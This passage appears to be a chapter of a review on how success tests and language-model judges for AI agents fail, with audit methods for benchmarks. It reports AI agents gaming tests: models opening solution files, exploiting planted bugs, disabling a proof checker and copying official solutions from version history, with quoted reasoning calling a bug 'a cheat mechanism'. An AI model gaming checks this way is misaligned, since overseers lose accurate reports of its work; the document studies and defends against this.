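Zheng and colleagues compared MineCLIP with MCU's automatic judge. For this judge, GPT-4o first writes criteria for the task under six headings, including progress, efficiency and creativity, before receiving any video of an attempt. It then receives one in every 30 frames of the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 1 under each heading, citing evidence from the frames. The judge did worse without the written criteria. At 20 frames per second, the sampled frames would be 1.5 seconds apart, so a quick click in a crafting menu could fall between them.

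Twenty expert players watched pairs of videos of the same task and chose the better one. The table shows each method's F1 score for predicting their choices. F1 combines the share of the method's picks that were right with the share of the right answers it found, and a perfect score is 100.

| Kind of task | MineCLIP | MCU's judge with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 11 | 100 |
| Building | 45 | 85 |
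| Crafting | 44 | 62 |
| Mining | 73 | 73 |
| Exploring | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 34.6 | 84.0 |

GPT-4o did much better than MineCLIP overall but only matched it on mining, and two smaller models beat GPT-4o on crafting. The whole comparison used only 236 pairs, and scores of 0 and 100 suggest that some categories contained few of them. MineCLIP's average was lower than expected from a coin toss if the two answers were equally common, so its scores may partly reflect how the researchers converted its numerical outputs into choices.

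MCU reports 91.5% agreement with people, averaged over the six headings. Agreement is lower for task progress (84%), the heading closest to a test of success or failure, and higher for creativity (100%) and avoiding unnecessary actions (96%).

The players also rated single videos. On task progress, the judge's scores agreed with the players' scores nearly as well as the players' scores agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.83. On creativity, both correlations were lower, at 0.63 and 0.69.

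None of these figures is an error rate for a success test. The researchers excluded pairs that the players called a tie or equally bad, which left the clearer cases. A judge can also rank two videos correctly and still be wrong about whether either agent finished. MCU reports partial progress even for agents that never complete a task, so using it as a success test would require a cut-off score checked against people's verdicts.

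### Comments that mislead a judge

A judge may read claims made by the system it is judging. This happened in ACES, which generates programming puzzles and has a language model label them. Comments the generator had written in the puzzles misled the labelling model. For example, a comment might describe a puzzle as a graph search when its code only sorts a list.

Removing the comments before the model labels a puzzle prevents this error, but names in the code can mislead the model in the same way, so a function called `search_graph` might need renaming too. Removing comments also takes away accurate explanations that would have helped the model understand difficult code.

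Voyager's critic avoids this problem because it is given neither the program nor the messages the program prints. One program in Voyager's library prints "5 raw iron smelted" without checking whether the smelting worked. This message might lead a critic to pass a failed attempt, but a critic given only the inventory has to look for the iron there.

### OMNI-EPIC: a task and its test from the same model

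The alternative to a judge is to have a model write a test once, as code. *OMNI-EPIC* does this for tasks in a physics simulator, mostly with a simple robot that can drive, turn and jump. It keeps an archive of tasks that its agents have learned or failed to learn, and repeats these steps:

1. A language model reads some similar tasks from the archive and describes a new one in English.
2. A language model writes Python code for the world, the reward, the end of the episode and a success test called `get_success`.
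3. If the code fails to run, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.
4. Another prompt compares the task with similar ones and discards it if it isn't interesting enough.
5. An agent trains on the reward, and the success test then determines whether it has learned the task.

If the agent passes, the task goes into the archive and the agent can serve as the starting point for learning similar tasks. If it fails, the model may change the reward or simplify the world, and the agent trains again. If the agent keeps failing, the task goes into the archive as a failure.

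The researchers first tried using a model to assess snapshots of the robot, but found such models too inaccurate, so they had the success tests written in code. In a study with 50 participants, the coded tests matched people's verdicts 72.7% of the time. This figure doesn't separate false passes from missed successes, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agents succeeded. If people judged 70% of the attempts successful, a test that always returned true would match their verdicts 70% of the time.

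*OMNI-EPIC* argues that its success tests are less exposed to reward hacking than its rewards, because the agent doesn't train on the tests. This is true while one agent learns one task, but over the whole run, test results determine which tasks and agents the system builds on. When an agent fails, the model can also rewrite the code that contains the test, and it could accidentally make the test easier to pass.

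### A clean-up test that accepts a mess

Running the code can catch a missing bracket, but it can't show whether the test matches the task. One published example asks the robot to clean up a construction site. It must pick up bricks, metal scraps and wooden planks, put each piece in the right bin and return to where it started. In simplified form, the generated test works like this:

```python
# The reward function runs this for every piece of debris.
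if touching(robot, piece):
    picked[piece] = True
if picked[piece] and touching(piece, correct_bin(piece)):
    placed[piece] = True

def get_success():
    return all(placed.values()) and distance(robot, start) < 1.0
```

The code counts touching a piece as picking it up, and contact with the bin as placing it. Once it has marked a piece as placed, it never checks that piece again. It also builds each bin as a solid block, so nothing can go inside. The table gives the verdicts on some constructed histories.

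| What happens | Generated test | Is the debris in the bins? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot pushes each piece against the side of its bin and returns | true | no |
| The robot does the same, but knocks the pieces away again before returning | true | no |
| The robot only touches the metal, a moving excavator knocks it against its bin, and the robot deals with the rest as in the first row | true | no |
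| The robot leaves one brick untouched and returns | false | no |

The third history is possible because the excavator's path runs through the metal bin. The robot has no arm and can't do the task as described, so every pass in this world would be a false pass.

The test could also miss a success with hollow bins and a robot that could lift things. If a brick landed on other bricks without touching the bin, the code would never mark it as placed.

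A better test would ignore these records and check where every piece is at the end. It would accept the brick on top of the others and reject debris lying outside. But the model would also have to build hollow bins, and the robot would need an arm. It would be easier to keep the existing robot and change the task to pushing each kind of debris into a marked area.

The test also depends on the reward function, which sets the records that `get_success` reads, so a mistake about what counts as placing affects both. An agent would receive reward for the same behaviour that makes the test return true, and comparing the two results wouldn't reveal the error.

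This test comes from a run in which the researchers generated 200 tasks and assumed that each could be solved. They trained no agents in that run, so no agent exploited the test.

### Rewards that a model revises

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, used GPT-4 to write rewards for Minecraft agents. They kept coded success tests, such as having diamond ore in view less than two metres away, and had the model write the shaped rewards around them. The reward function receives:

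- the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, now and one step earlier
- the change in the inventory since the previous step
- the agent's health and past positions
- a memory in which it can store information between steps

GPT-4 writes and revises the reward function in three roles, each with its own prompt. The Designer writes the function, and the Critic reviews the code up to three times. After an agent has trained on the reward, the Analyzer reads the last 32 steps of ten failed episodes and suggests changes. The Designer then revises the function, and training starts again.

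Fixing one problem in a reward function can create another, as happened in the search for diamonds. The first reward encouraged movement, so the agent walked back and forth. The Designer changed the function to favour places the agent hadn't visited. The agent also kept dying in lava, so the Designer added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent then learned to look up or down to avoid seeing lava, which stopped it from exploring. The Designer then penalised those viewing angles, and the agent learned to turn left or right and continue its search.

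Each part of the process improved the final result. All the agents in this table started from a model trained to imitate recorded play.

| Version | Episodes in which the agent found diamond ore |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9% |
| Success test as the only reward | 0.5% |
| Designer | 35.1% |
| Designer and Critic | 40.5% |
| Designer and Analyzer | 43.1% |
| Designer, Critic and Analyzer | 45.2% |

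Training on the Designer's reward without either kind of feedback left the agent worse than before. With the finished system, the agent reached a tree in 73.4% of episodes, compared with 65.6% when MineCLIP was used as the reward, and a cow in 56.3%, compared with 44.9%. Underground, MineCLIP hardly improved on imitation because most scenes looked alike.

The Critic helps with mistakes that don't stop the program. For example, a function may check for "magma" when the game calls the block "lava". The function runs without an error but never applies the penalty.

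Li and colleagues say the Critic also catches misunderstandings of the task, but its prompt tells it not to check whether the reward fits the task description. The prompt also allows the Critic to judge a line of code by its comment, but then tells it to "only rely on the comments", presumably with a "not" missing. A Critic that followed this instruction literally would have the weakness that caused trouble in ACES.

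### Walking towards the same diamond twice

The published reward for finding diamonds still has a loophole. The agent gains reward for getting closer to a visible diamond and loses reward for moving away from it, but distance has no effect when the diamond is out of view. An agent could therefore keep earning reward by approaching a diamond, turning round, walking away without seeing it and approaching it again, much like the simulated bicycle that earned reward by riding in circles.

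Suppose the diamond is 4.5 metres away. The agent moves 0.2 metres or turns 15 degrees per step, and the function gives a reward of 0.1 for each step closer. Walking 10 steps forward therefore earns 1 point. The agent then takes 12 steps to turn round, 10 to walk back and 12 to face the diamond again. These 34 steps bring no reward or penalty, so the agent can earn 1 point every 44 steps by repeating this cycle.

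If reaching the diamond ends the episode, the agent gets 1.1 points for the last step and nothing afterwards. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, walking straight to the diamond is worth about 2.1 points, and repeating the loop forever is worth about 2.7.

The researchers don't report any agent doing this. They penalised agents for departing from behaviour learned by imitation, which may have prevented it. The Analyzer might not recognise the loop, because 32 steps cover less than one round. Li and colleagues give circling around lava as an example of behaviour too long for it to analyse.

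The Designer could fix the function by using its memory to store the agent's closest distance so far and rewarding the agent only when it gets closer than that. The agent would then get no reward on the second approach. However, if it lost sight of one diamond and found another farther away, it would get no reward for approaching the new one until it got closer than it had been to the first.

The Analyzer has a more general limitation because it reads only failed episodes. If the success test wrongly accepts an episode, the Analyzer never receives it. The revision loop can make an agent pass more often, but it can't detect false passes.

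### Comparing judges with generated tests

A judge costs money for every attempt. MCU's judge was 8.1 times cheaper and 4.8 times faster than human raters, which makes it practical for scoring a benchmark, but training needs far more verdicts. OpenAI's Minecraft agent played about 1.4 million episodes, so a judge would have cost about $14,000 at one cent per episode, and much more if it also gave rewards during each episode. Colas and colleagues chose a simple learning method partly to limit these costs. Motif reduced the cost by training a small network to reproduce a language model's preferences.

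A generated test requires the language model only when it is being written or revised, an overhead that Li and colleagues call negligible compared with training. But the test can read only what the simulator exposes, so it has little relevant information when the task is to build something that looks like a castle, or when a commercial game keeps its state hidden.

Code is also easier to inspect than a language model judge. Anyone who reads the clean-up test can see that it accepts debris outside a bin, and can change the line that allows this. The judge produces an explanation with each verdict, but it may not decide the next case the same way.

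The reported error rates don't show which approach is more accurate. MCU measured how well a judge chose between two videos, while OMNI-EPIC measured how often a coded test's result matched people's judgments of success. The studies also used different tasks, and neither reported separate rates for false passes and missed successes.

The rates at which a test accepts real successes and wrongly accepts failures matter most when an agent tries something new. If those rates are 90% and 10%, the test's verdicts match people's judgments 90% of the time, however often the agent succeeds.

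| Agent's real success rate | Attempts correctly passed | Attempts falsely passed | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 68% |

The second row will often apply to an agent that invents tasks at the edge of its ability. If the agent saves every attempt that passes the test as a new skill, most of those skills won't work, even though the test looks accurate.

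These measurements also describe older models. Voyager's critic was a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, and MCU's judge was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but we can't tell from these figures how many fewer. The SEAR agent whose own test reported mostly false successes is a more recent reason for caution, although that result came from a single run and doesn't establish a typical error rate.

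## Language-model agents that exploit tests, and how tests are audited

An agent can use a loophole only if it is capable enough to find it, as with the NetHack agent that explored well enough to discover the false Oracle. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied their agents' capability to see how it affects reward hacking. Their agents were neural networks that learned one simulator at a time. More recent studies examine language models, which can read a game's code and look for faults before making a move.

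### Abrupt shifts in more capable agents

Pan and colleagues used four simulators: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents on each, and measured the true reward separately. They made agents more capable in four ways:

- larger networks, with parameter counts that differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000
- more training steps
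- finer control, such as cars that can adjust their acceleration in smaller amounts
- better information, such as more random testing for the virus

For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as capability rose. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain network size because the larger agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

One of the abrupt falls came in a highway-merging task like the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, with average speed as the proxy for short journeys. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. In a hypothetical case with 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, all 21 drive at 20 metres per second if the car merges. If it stops, the other 20 can drive at 22, which raises the average to 20 × 22 / 21 ≈ 20.95 even though one car never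 arrives.

A researcher who tested only the smaller agents would have seen them merge properly and might have trusted the proxy. Checking whether the proxy correlated with the true reward would also have given little protection, because Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the two in most cases they checked, even where reward hacking occurred.

Greater capability did no harm with the other four proxies. One of them rewarded a Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more. However, some agents survived without flying by using a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, much like the program that paused Tetris.

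The count of five also depends on how the researchers raised capability. Another Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. Their summary, which mainly covers network size, lists it as harmless, but training on it for longer first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

### Loopholes planted in text games

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, measured how often language models use loopholes by planting them. They started from TextArena, a collection of games played in text, and gave the agent a small simulated file system alongside each game. They placed four kinds of loophole in it:

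- a file containing the solution
- the game's source code, with a bug that the agent can exploit
- in two-player games, a file containing the opponent's instructions
- in two-player games, a file whose contents the game adds to what the opponent reads each turn

For each loophole, the researchers wrote a function that takes the agent's observation and action and returns 1 if the action uses the loophole, for example by opening the solution file. Detection therefore doesn't require a person or another model to judge the episode.

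In Wordle, the player deduces a hidden five-letter word from feedback on each guess. The game's success test only needs to compare the guess with the hidden word, so it also accepts a word that the agent read in a file instead of deducing. The planted bug accepts guesses that are too short and fills in the missing letters from the hidden word.

In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The planted bug allows that illegal move. A test that checks only the discs' final positions would accept a solution that used the bug, because it relies on the game to enforce the rules.

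The bug also saves more moves in games with more discs. With three discs, the shortest legal solution takes 2³ − 1 = 7 moves. If any disc can go on any other, five moves are enough. Two discs go to the spare peg, the largest goes to its destination, and the other two follow. With seven discs, the bug cuts the shortest solution from 127 moves to 13.

### Twelve models compared

Roth and colleagues tested twelve models on 21 games. Each model played five series of three games for every combination of game and loophole, with memory carried over between games in a series. The hack rate is the share of series in which the model used a planted loophole at least once. The average hack rate in the table covers all four kinds of loophole. The last column gives the model's win rate in games where it used no loophole.

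| Model | Opened solution file | Used bug | Average hack rate | Wins without hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 20.2% | 55.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 40% | 19.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 23.6% | 40% | 23.3% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 8.5% | 52.3% |
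| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12% | 50% | 22.7% | 51.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 28.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 10.0% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11% | 44% | 13.8% | 48.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 9.0% | 39.6% |

The average over all models was 17.2%. Bugs were the most commonly used loophole, at 34.8%, and writing to the opponent's input was the least common, at 3.8%. A model's rate for one loophole is a poor predictor of its rate for another. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened the solution file but used a bug in 28% of its series. Small differences in bug rates mean little, because only five games had a planted bug and each model played about 25 series of them. At that sample size, 28% is about seven series and 40% is about ten.

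Across the twelve models, the correlation between the last two columns is 0.33, and it drops to 0.08 without Gemma, the weakest model, so these figures do not support a simple claim that stronger models exploit more. The last column is an imperfect measure of strength. If a model hacks mainly in the games it finds hard, its hack-free record is left with mostly easy games and overstates its strength.

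### What raised and lowered the rates

In further experiments on up to five of the models, Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two, and Tower of Hanoi harder by raising the number of discs from three to seven. In most combinations of model and game, the hack rate rose with each increase in difficulty.

This may explain why the relationship between strength and hacking is weak. A stronger model is better at finding loopholes, but fewer games are hard for it, so loopholes help it less.

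The agent hacked less often when the prompt told it to follow the rules, and less still when the prompt explicitly forbade hacking, but the rate did not reach zero. Telling the agent that another model would replace it if it lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini hacked less under this kind of pressure.

**Hiding the solution file** more deeply also reduced hacking. At the easiest setting, the prompt told the agent where the file was, and Qwen and Kimi opened it every time. Neither opened it at any harder setting. Opening the file at the easiest setting is weak evidence of hacking, because an agent could reasonably take the prompt as permission to read it.

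In series of ten Wordle games, models often needed several games to discover the solution file, but once they had opened it, they almost always opened it again in later games. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the agent remembers where to look and can reuse the loophole with little effort. In some series, the model may also have been more prone to hacking from the start, which would raise the hacking rate after a first hack even if that hack had no effect on later ones.

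### Do the models know that the route is unintended?

In some cases, the models' written reasoning indicates that they know they are exploiting a flaw. In a Wordle game with two guesses, one model read the source code, called the short-word bug "a cheat mechanism" and planned to use it. It then searched the file system, found the answer file and guessed the word. In Tower of Hanoi, o3 wrote that it could "cheat by making direct moves". Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the same fault as a bug in the code before deciding to exploit it.

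Other reasoning is harder to interpret. In one Wordle game, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the short-word bug because it violated the rules, then searched for where the game stores the hidden word. It seems to have treated the rules of Wordle as binding without applying them to the file system. The prompt encourages this reading by stating that the agent has access to the files and that using them does not count as a turn.

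Roth and colleagues published a selection of these passages but did not count how many hacks the agents admitted to. They concede that an agent may open a file out of curiosity and that a weaker model may trigger a bug by accident. Their detector is limited in a similar way to the games' success tests. It records that the agent read the solution file but not whether it meant to cheat, and it misses any loophole the researchers did not plant.

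### When the test is a set of software checks

Coding benchmarks use success tests of the same form. The agent receives a software project and a request, such as to fix a bug. When the agent finishes, the benchmark runs checks on the resulting files and counts the task as done if every check passes. This is a state test, so it gives the same result whether the agent wrote the fix or copied it from someone else.

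Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) describe two passes of this kind in their paper on *BenchShield*, a system for detecting reward hacking in such benchmarks. In a theorem-proving task, the agent's submission switched off part of the proof checker, so the checker accepted an invalid proof. In another task, the agent was supposed to work out which customer records belonged together, but it found the hidden answers online and converted them into the required format. This result was correct, and no check on the submitted file could have distinguished it from honest work.

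The researchers labelled 456 histories from three benchmarks and found reward hacking in 314, or 69%. The agents usually worked on the task legitimately first. The median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through the history, and the median first successful one came at 76%.

The 69% describes the paper's sample rather than how often agents cheat in general, although the introduction presents it as confirming the scale of the problem. The researchers drew the sample from more than 31,000 public runs, keeping only those with complete records, and included exploits that someone had deliberately elicited. For one benchmark, SkillsBench, they labelled 55 of 23,648 runs and found hacking in 48 (87%). If none of the unlabelled runs contained hacking, the rate across all SkillsBench runs would be 0.2%. The sample is useful for studying how exploits work because it contains so many of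 them.

### Unearned passes across model releases

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined the histories of 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They call a pass "unearned" if the agent did not show the capability the task was meant to measure. They count an unearned pass as a violation only if there is direct evidence that the agent had a concrete way around the test, that it deliberately chose to use it, and that this was connected to the grade.

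The table shows their results for SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. It compares tasks that every model from the same company passed. For the two newest models, it includes only the tasks from this group that they also passed.

| Model | Tasks compared | Violations | Other unearned passes | All unearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 0 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 0 | 73% |
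| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 29 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 2 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 4 | 4% |

On this benchmark, violations rose steeply and then almost disappeared. Most involved a copy of the official solution that was still in the project's version history. The rise for the OpenAI models is smaller if all unearned passes are counted, because GPT-5.1 Codex already had 29 such passes without clear evidence of intent. On MCP Atlas, where agents answer questions with online tools, no model had violations in more than 4% of the compared tasks.

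Luo and colleagues stress that these rates do not measure a model's general tendency to cheat. They reused runs from existing evaluations, in which some agents could reach the version history or the internet and others perhaps could not. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and the other models had one, and a single violation in any attempt was enough to mark the task. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol also passed all 104 of their tasks, so the sample probably favoured tasks they could pass.

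Looking only at passes is also a problem because a task drops out of the comparison if a newer model stops copying the solution and then fails. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had passed 12 of those through violations. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the two models on the 36 tasks that both had passed, where the violation rate still fell from 67% to 11%. They do not attribute the drop to better alignment, because a change in what the agents could access may also have contributed.

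These results are mixed, like those from the text games. Some newer models found loopholes that their predecessors had missed, but the newest models used them much less. How often a model exploits a test depends on which loopholes the benchmark leaves open, which of them the model can find, and whether it tends to use the ones it finds.

### First audit: run a correct solution

Someone who writes a success test can check it before relying on it. One example is *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the game company Roblox in which language models modify games inside Roblox's editor. Some of its tests then run the modified game to see how it behaves. The best of 13 models solved 51.7% of the 84 core tasks on a single attempt. In a separate set of 29 tasks, models must repair a planted fault.

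The first step in auditing a test is to write a reference solution by hand and confirm that it passes. If it fails, the test or its setup is broken. The researchers dropped three of the benchmark's 117 tasks because of faulty checks. One check crashed on a new version of the game engine, one relied on a condition that the setup never created, and one required behaviour that the instruction did not make clear.

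This step also helps explain a score of zero. Six of the core tasks were not solved by any model in 16 attempts each. The reference solutions passed, and the researchers found no mismatch between each check and its instruction, so the tasks are probably just hard.

However, a test that accepts one correct solution may still reject others. In one example, the agent has to make a player's health recover at ten points per second, starting two seconds after damage. The test damages the player, then requires health to stay at 50 for 1.4 seconds, reach exactly 60 at 2.1 seconds and be 70 at 3.1 seconds. The table applies these conditions to five constructed implementations, assuming that the instruction contains no other requirements.

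| How health recovers after damage | 1.4 s | 2.1 s | 3.1 s | Test | As instructed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits two seconds, then adds 10 points at once every second | 50 | 60 | 70 | true | yes |
| Waits two seconds, then rises smoothly | 50 | 51 | 61 | false | yes |
| Never recovers | 50 | 50 | 50 | false | no |
| Adds 10 points every second without waiting | 60 | 70 | 80 | false | no |
| Waits two seconds, adds 10 points twice, then stops for good | 50 | 60 | 70 | true | no |

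If the reference solution adds health in steps, it passes the test, and the audit does not reveal the missed success in the second row. To find that error, someone would have to write several solutions that work in different ways. The audit also does not detect false passes, such as the one in the last row.

The audit mainly takes the time of someone who can write a correct solution for every task. Reference solutions can also leak, as SWE-Bench Pro shows. Turkel and colleagues published 67 of their solutions, which lets others repeat the audit, and withheld 46. They compared older and newer models and found no consistent sign that newer ones had gained more on the core tasks with published solutions. The margin of error was about plus or minus six percentage points, and the comparison could not detect a leak that had helped both generations equally.

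### Second audit: run wrong solutions

The next step is to confirm that the test rejects attempts known to be wrong. The simplest such attempt is to do nothing. OpenGameEval dropped a fourth task because an agent that did nothing passed it every time. The task was to correct a price written into the game's code, but the setup had never put the faulty price there.

The do-nothing agent also passes five of the remaining 113 tasks, including four core tasks. Turkel and colleagues kept these because they test whether an agent preserves something that already works. In three of the four core tasks, models failed 9% to 22% of attempts by breaking a game that would have passed untouched. These failures are a reason to keep the checks, but not to count a pass as a completed request. Under the current scoring, an agent that does nothing gets 4.8% (4 of 84) on the core tasks. In the fourth task, all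 13 models passed all 208 attempts, so the result doesn't distinguish them from each other or from the do-nothing agent.

An audit is more useful if it tries near misses as well as an agent that does nothing. The implementation in the last row of the health table is one example. For the eight-log test, near misses would include an agent that takes logs from a chest and one that keeps placing and breaking the same log. These are easy to run once someone has thought of them, but the audit cannot detect a wrong solution that nobody tried.

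A language model can search for more ways to cheat a test. Luo and colleagues cite a project in which one model does this, another changes the test to reject the cheats, and a third confirms that honest solutions still pass. The project found that 16% of the 1,968 tasks it examined could be cheated using only the task description. On one benchmark, the repairs reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 62% to zero, though a different attacker might still find a new way to cheat.

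### Third audit: separate the checker from the agent

A test that correctly handles every solution in the first two audits can still fail if the agent can read the expected answer, change the checker or alter the recorded result. The auditor therefore lists everything the checker reads and everything the agent can read or change, and looks for overlap. Where possible, the checker should run in a separate environment and receive only the work the agent was supposed to submit.

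Zheng and colleagues estimated which of the exploits in their BenchShield collection each protective measure would have prevented. They divided the exploits into seven categories. Running the checker in a separate environment would have prevented the exploit in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks in four categories: seeing protected information, changing files that the checker trusts, passing the checker undeclared material, and tampering with the source of the score. For protected information, hiding the checker's files until the agent had finished would have achieved most of the benefit.

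Separating the checker from the agent takes engineering work, but no language model and no human judgement for each run. It cannot fix a test that checks for the wrong thing. MineDojo's wool test would accept wool from a dead sheep even if the agent had no access to the checker. In the BenchShield estimates, none of the measures helped with such tests, or with checkers that treat a crash as a success. The invalid proof and the copied customer records both passed even though the checker ran separately.

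A test also cannot be completely separated from the agent's code when it has to check how that code behaves. OpenGameEval never shows the agent the reference solution, and it starts the test session only after the agent has finished editing. But the session still has to run the agent's scripts to check their behaviour in the game.

### Fourth audit: read the histories that passed

The remaining audit examines what agents did. It can reveal false passes that nobody anticipated, because a reader can compare the behaviour with the intended task rather than with a list of known faults.

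Luo and colleagues' procedure combines code with language models:

1. A program searches each passing history for warning signs, such as access to the project's version history.
2. A language model reads the history, the submission and the checker's output, and classifies the pass as legitimate, unearned or a violation.
3. A second model argues the other side. If the first called the pass legitimate, the second looks for a violation. If the first called it unearned, the second tests the evidence.
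4. When the two disagree, another model decides. This changed the result in 7.9% of cases.

Two of the researchers checked the procedure by independently labelling 39 histories. They agreed on 31, and the procedure matched their labels on all 31. This is encouraging, but it excludes the eight histories they disagreed on, which were the hardest to classify. The procedure also treats a pass as legitimate unless it finds evidence otherwise, so it probably misses some false passes.

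The accuracy of an audit depends heavily on what the record of a run contains. Zheng and colleagues gave a language model only the task, the agent's transcript and the result, and the model correctly identified reward hacking 36% of the time. BenchShield also records what happened in the surrounding system, such as which files reached the checker. It reached a verdict on 126 of 144 test runs, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. On tasks that had a loophole, it wrongly flagged three of 50 honest agents.

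A complete BenchShield audit cost $5 to $10 per run. OpenGameEval's core results include about 8,000 passing attempts, so auditing all of them at that price would cost $40,000 to $80,000. Checking a random sample is much cheaper. If 5% of the passes were false, the chance of finding no false passes in a random sample of 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 5%, provided that the reader can recognise a false pass. But a sample of 60 would probably miss a loophole that appears in one pass out of a thousand, and further training could make such a loophole common.

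An auditor could also choose to read histories that look suspicious. Turkel and colleagues recorded whether agents inspected the relevant parts of a game before changing them. On tasks that only required changes to objects in the game, agents that inspected all of those objects first passed 13.4 percentage points more often than agents that inspected none, comparing runs by the same model on the same task. A pass without any inspection may have been a lucky guess, so it makes sense to read those histories first. The researchers suggest that inspection might also serve as a training reward, but an agent could then earn the reward by looking at objects without using what it found.

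An auditor who reads only the passes won't find successes that the test wrongly marked as failures, so the auditor needs to sample failures too. Pan and colleagues tested a possible shortcut, comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent, and found it unreliable. Each of the three detectors in their main comparison did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five problems.

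### After a repair, run the agents again

Luo and colleagues found that repeating a recorded exploit and confirming that it fails is not enough to show that a loophole found in an audit has been closed. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, they removed a protected file from the version history, and the recorded exploit stopped working. But another copy remained elsewhere in the system, and one of seven new attempts read it. After they removed that copy too, new attempts failed to reach the file, and one of them passed legitimately.

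Their repair of a robotics task shows that closing a loophole can make a task much harder to pass. The agent had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot from supplied files, and three models had passed by downloading the original description from different websites. Blocking individual sites would have left others available, so the researchers cut off external network access. Each model then made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed. In that attempt, Fable 5 worked out the positions of the robot's joints from the shapes of its parts.
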